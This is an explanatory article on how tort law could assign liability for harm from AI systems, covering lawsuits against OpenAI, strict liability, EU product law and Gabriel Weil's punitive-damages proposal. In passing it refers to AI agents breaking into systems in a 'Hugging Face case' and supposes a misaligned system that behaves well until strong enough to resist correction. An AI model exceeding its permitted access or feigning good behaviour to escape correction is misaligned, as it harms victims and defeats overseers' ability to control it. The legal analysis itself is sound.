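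Florida had already sued in June 2026, before the attack, over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's complaint combines claims under the state's consumer-protection statute with common-law claims. Common law, which judges develop case by case, includes negligence and strict liability for defective products. Florida alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded repeated expert warnings, put speed ahead of safety, and released a product that encourages violence and self-harm. The allegation about warnings describes recklessness, which Florida would not have to prove for a strict-liability claim.

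Florida has opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI can point to a gunman who chose to kill in that case, but it has no such person to blame in the Hugging Face case unless a court treats OpenAI's own agents as independent wrongdoers.

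Private plaintiffs are using product liability too. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit filed in Los Angeles over the suicide of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user. The plaintiffs allege that an upgrade to the product caused his mental illness and death. In design-defect cases, however, many American courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. In practice, this test is close to negligence, even when the claim is called strict liability.

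### Liability without fault

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the AI companies are like the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. He said such an owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and so is responsible for failing to lock the cage. The traditional legal rule is stricter, and generally makes someone who keeps a tiger liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked.

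The law also holds people liable for harm from some activities even when they were not careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They did not properly seal some old shafts underneath it, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped.

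American courts developed this into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's modern summary, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The victim then has to prove only that the activity caused the harm and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous.

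It is unclear whether the strict liability rule would cover testing or releasing an advanced AI model. Reasonable care does not yet make these models reliable, which favours applying the rule. But in 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical through Chicago in a leaking railway car. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful maintenance can prevent leaks, so negligence law was adequate. OpenAI or Anthropic could make the same argument about the break-ins, since a properly closed internet connection would have prevented most of them, but this comes close to admitting negligence. The rule's requirement of physical harm would also exclude many cyberattacks. And because more than a billion people use AI, a court may decide that at least some of it is in common use, which would count against applying the rule.

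English courts later made exceptions to the rule in *Rylands*, including one for the malicious act of a stranger. India's Supreme Court removed these exceptions for hazardous industries in 1986, two years after Bhopal, in a case about a gas leak in Delhi. Without them, a company in Union Carbide's position could be liable even if it proved that a saboteur had put the water in the tank. The court also said that damages should reflect how much the company could afford.

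Liability for nuclear accidents also does not depend on motive. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a power station is liable for a nuclear accident whoever was at fault, even a supplier or a terrorist, unless war caused it. In return, the conventions let governments cap the operator's liability. They also require the operator to carry insurance. The United States has a comparable system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site has its own insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion.

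### Europe's new product law

Under European Union product liability law, a victim must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. These rules are in both the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive, which still covers older ones. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, and requires courts to consider whether a product can keep learning after its sale.

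Several of its rules address difficulties that come up with autonomous machines:

- If the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, and a defect is likely, the court must presume one. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.
- If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court also presumes a defect.
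- A manufacturer owes no less because somebody else contributed to the harm, for instance a hacker who exploited a flaw in the product.

The last of these is nearly the opposite of the clause that New York removed from the RAISE Act, under which another person's act could have excused the developer.

The directive still gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may withdraw this defence for certain products. Even where it remains available, a developer would struggle to use it for a tendency its own researchers had already described in print.

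None of this would have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, or damage to private property and data. The directive also doesn't cover models that a developer is still testing internally, because they are not yet on the market. Each member state must write the rules into its own law by the same date. If a country is late, its courts should read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim there generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself.

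### When the harm is too large to pay for

Strict liability can influence decisions that negligence law does not affect. The project from the discussion of blame had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. Its leaders owed the public one round of safety tests, costing $2 billion, which would cut the chance to 1 in 4,000. At $10 million a life, the remaining expected loss is $2.5 billion. If the leaders do the tests, they are not negligent, so the public bears that loss. Under strict liability the company would bear it, and would give up the project if it expected a profit of only $1 billion.

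That is true only if the company can pay. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected bill is $500 billion divided by 4,000, or $125 million. It would go ahead, and it would even gain by skipping the tests, which cost $2 billion and reduce its expected bill by only $375 million. Negligence law has the same weakness, because a court can't collect more than the company owns.

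The nuclear industry has already faced this problem. Japanese law puts no limit on what an operator owes, and after the 2011 Fukushima disaster the operator needed enormous government support to stay in business. Compensation has passed ¥10 trillion (roughly $65 billion), about four times the entire American pool.

In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California court to stop practices the groups consider dangerous. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a securities filing in which, by the groups' account, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry together might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, the threat of a lawsuit afterwards gives far too little protection, and it makes sense for the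 groups to ask for an order now instead of damages later.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and releasing unpredictable advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. He thinks negligence law is a poor fit because victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, when nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. He also wants developers to pay in advance by carrying more insurance for more dangerous models.

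Weil's more original idea concerns smaller accidents. When a system does harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the accident could easily have been much worse, he would have the court add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the example above, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $125 million of it, which leaves $2.375 billion that no court would ever collect. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the project first causes a lesser accident through the same weakness. A court could make the company face the missing sum by adding $23.75 billion to the damages for that accident:

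0.1 × $23.75 billion = $2.375 billion

The company could pay that, and it would have a strong reason to prevent both kinds of accident. But the method works only if a warning accident happens. If the chance of one were only 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would have to be $2.375 trillion, which the company again could not pay. A misaligned system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction might give no warning.

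Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar conduct, and Weil would drop that condition. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the lesser accident did $100 million of harm, the usual limit would be below $1 billion, a small fraction of what the calculation requires. Weil accepts that legislatures might have to act. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and if its estimate were off by a factor of ten, the damages would be too.

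An overestimate could stop a worthwhile project. Suppose the project also brings patients $5 billion of benefits that the company can't charge them for. Society would gain $6 billion against an expected loss of $2.5 billion, so the project is worth doing. The company would still abandon it under full strict liability, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only $1 billion of the benefit. Something like this happened with American vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people whether or not anyone was at fault.

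A government could protect innovation by paying for benefits that companies cannot charge for, while keeping the companies liable for harm. An exemption from liability would also protect innovation, but it would protect careless developers as much as careful ones. According to Tucker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2026 that the AI laboratories were asking for an exemption and that he opposed it.
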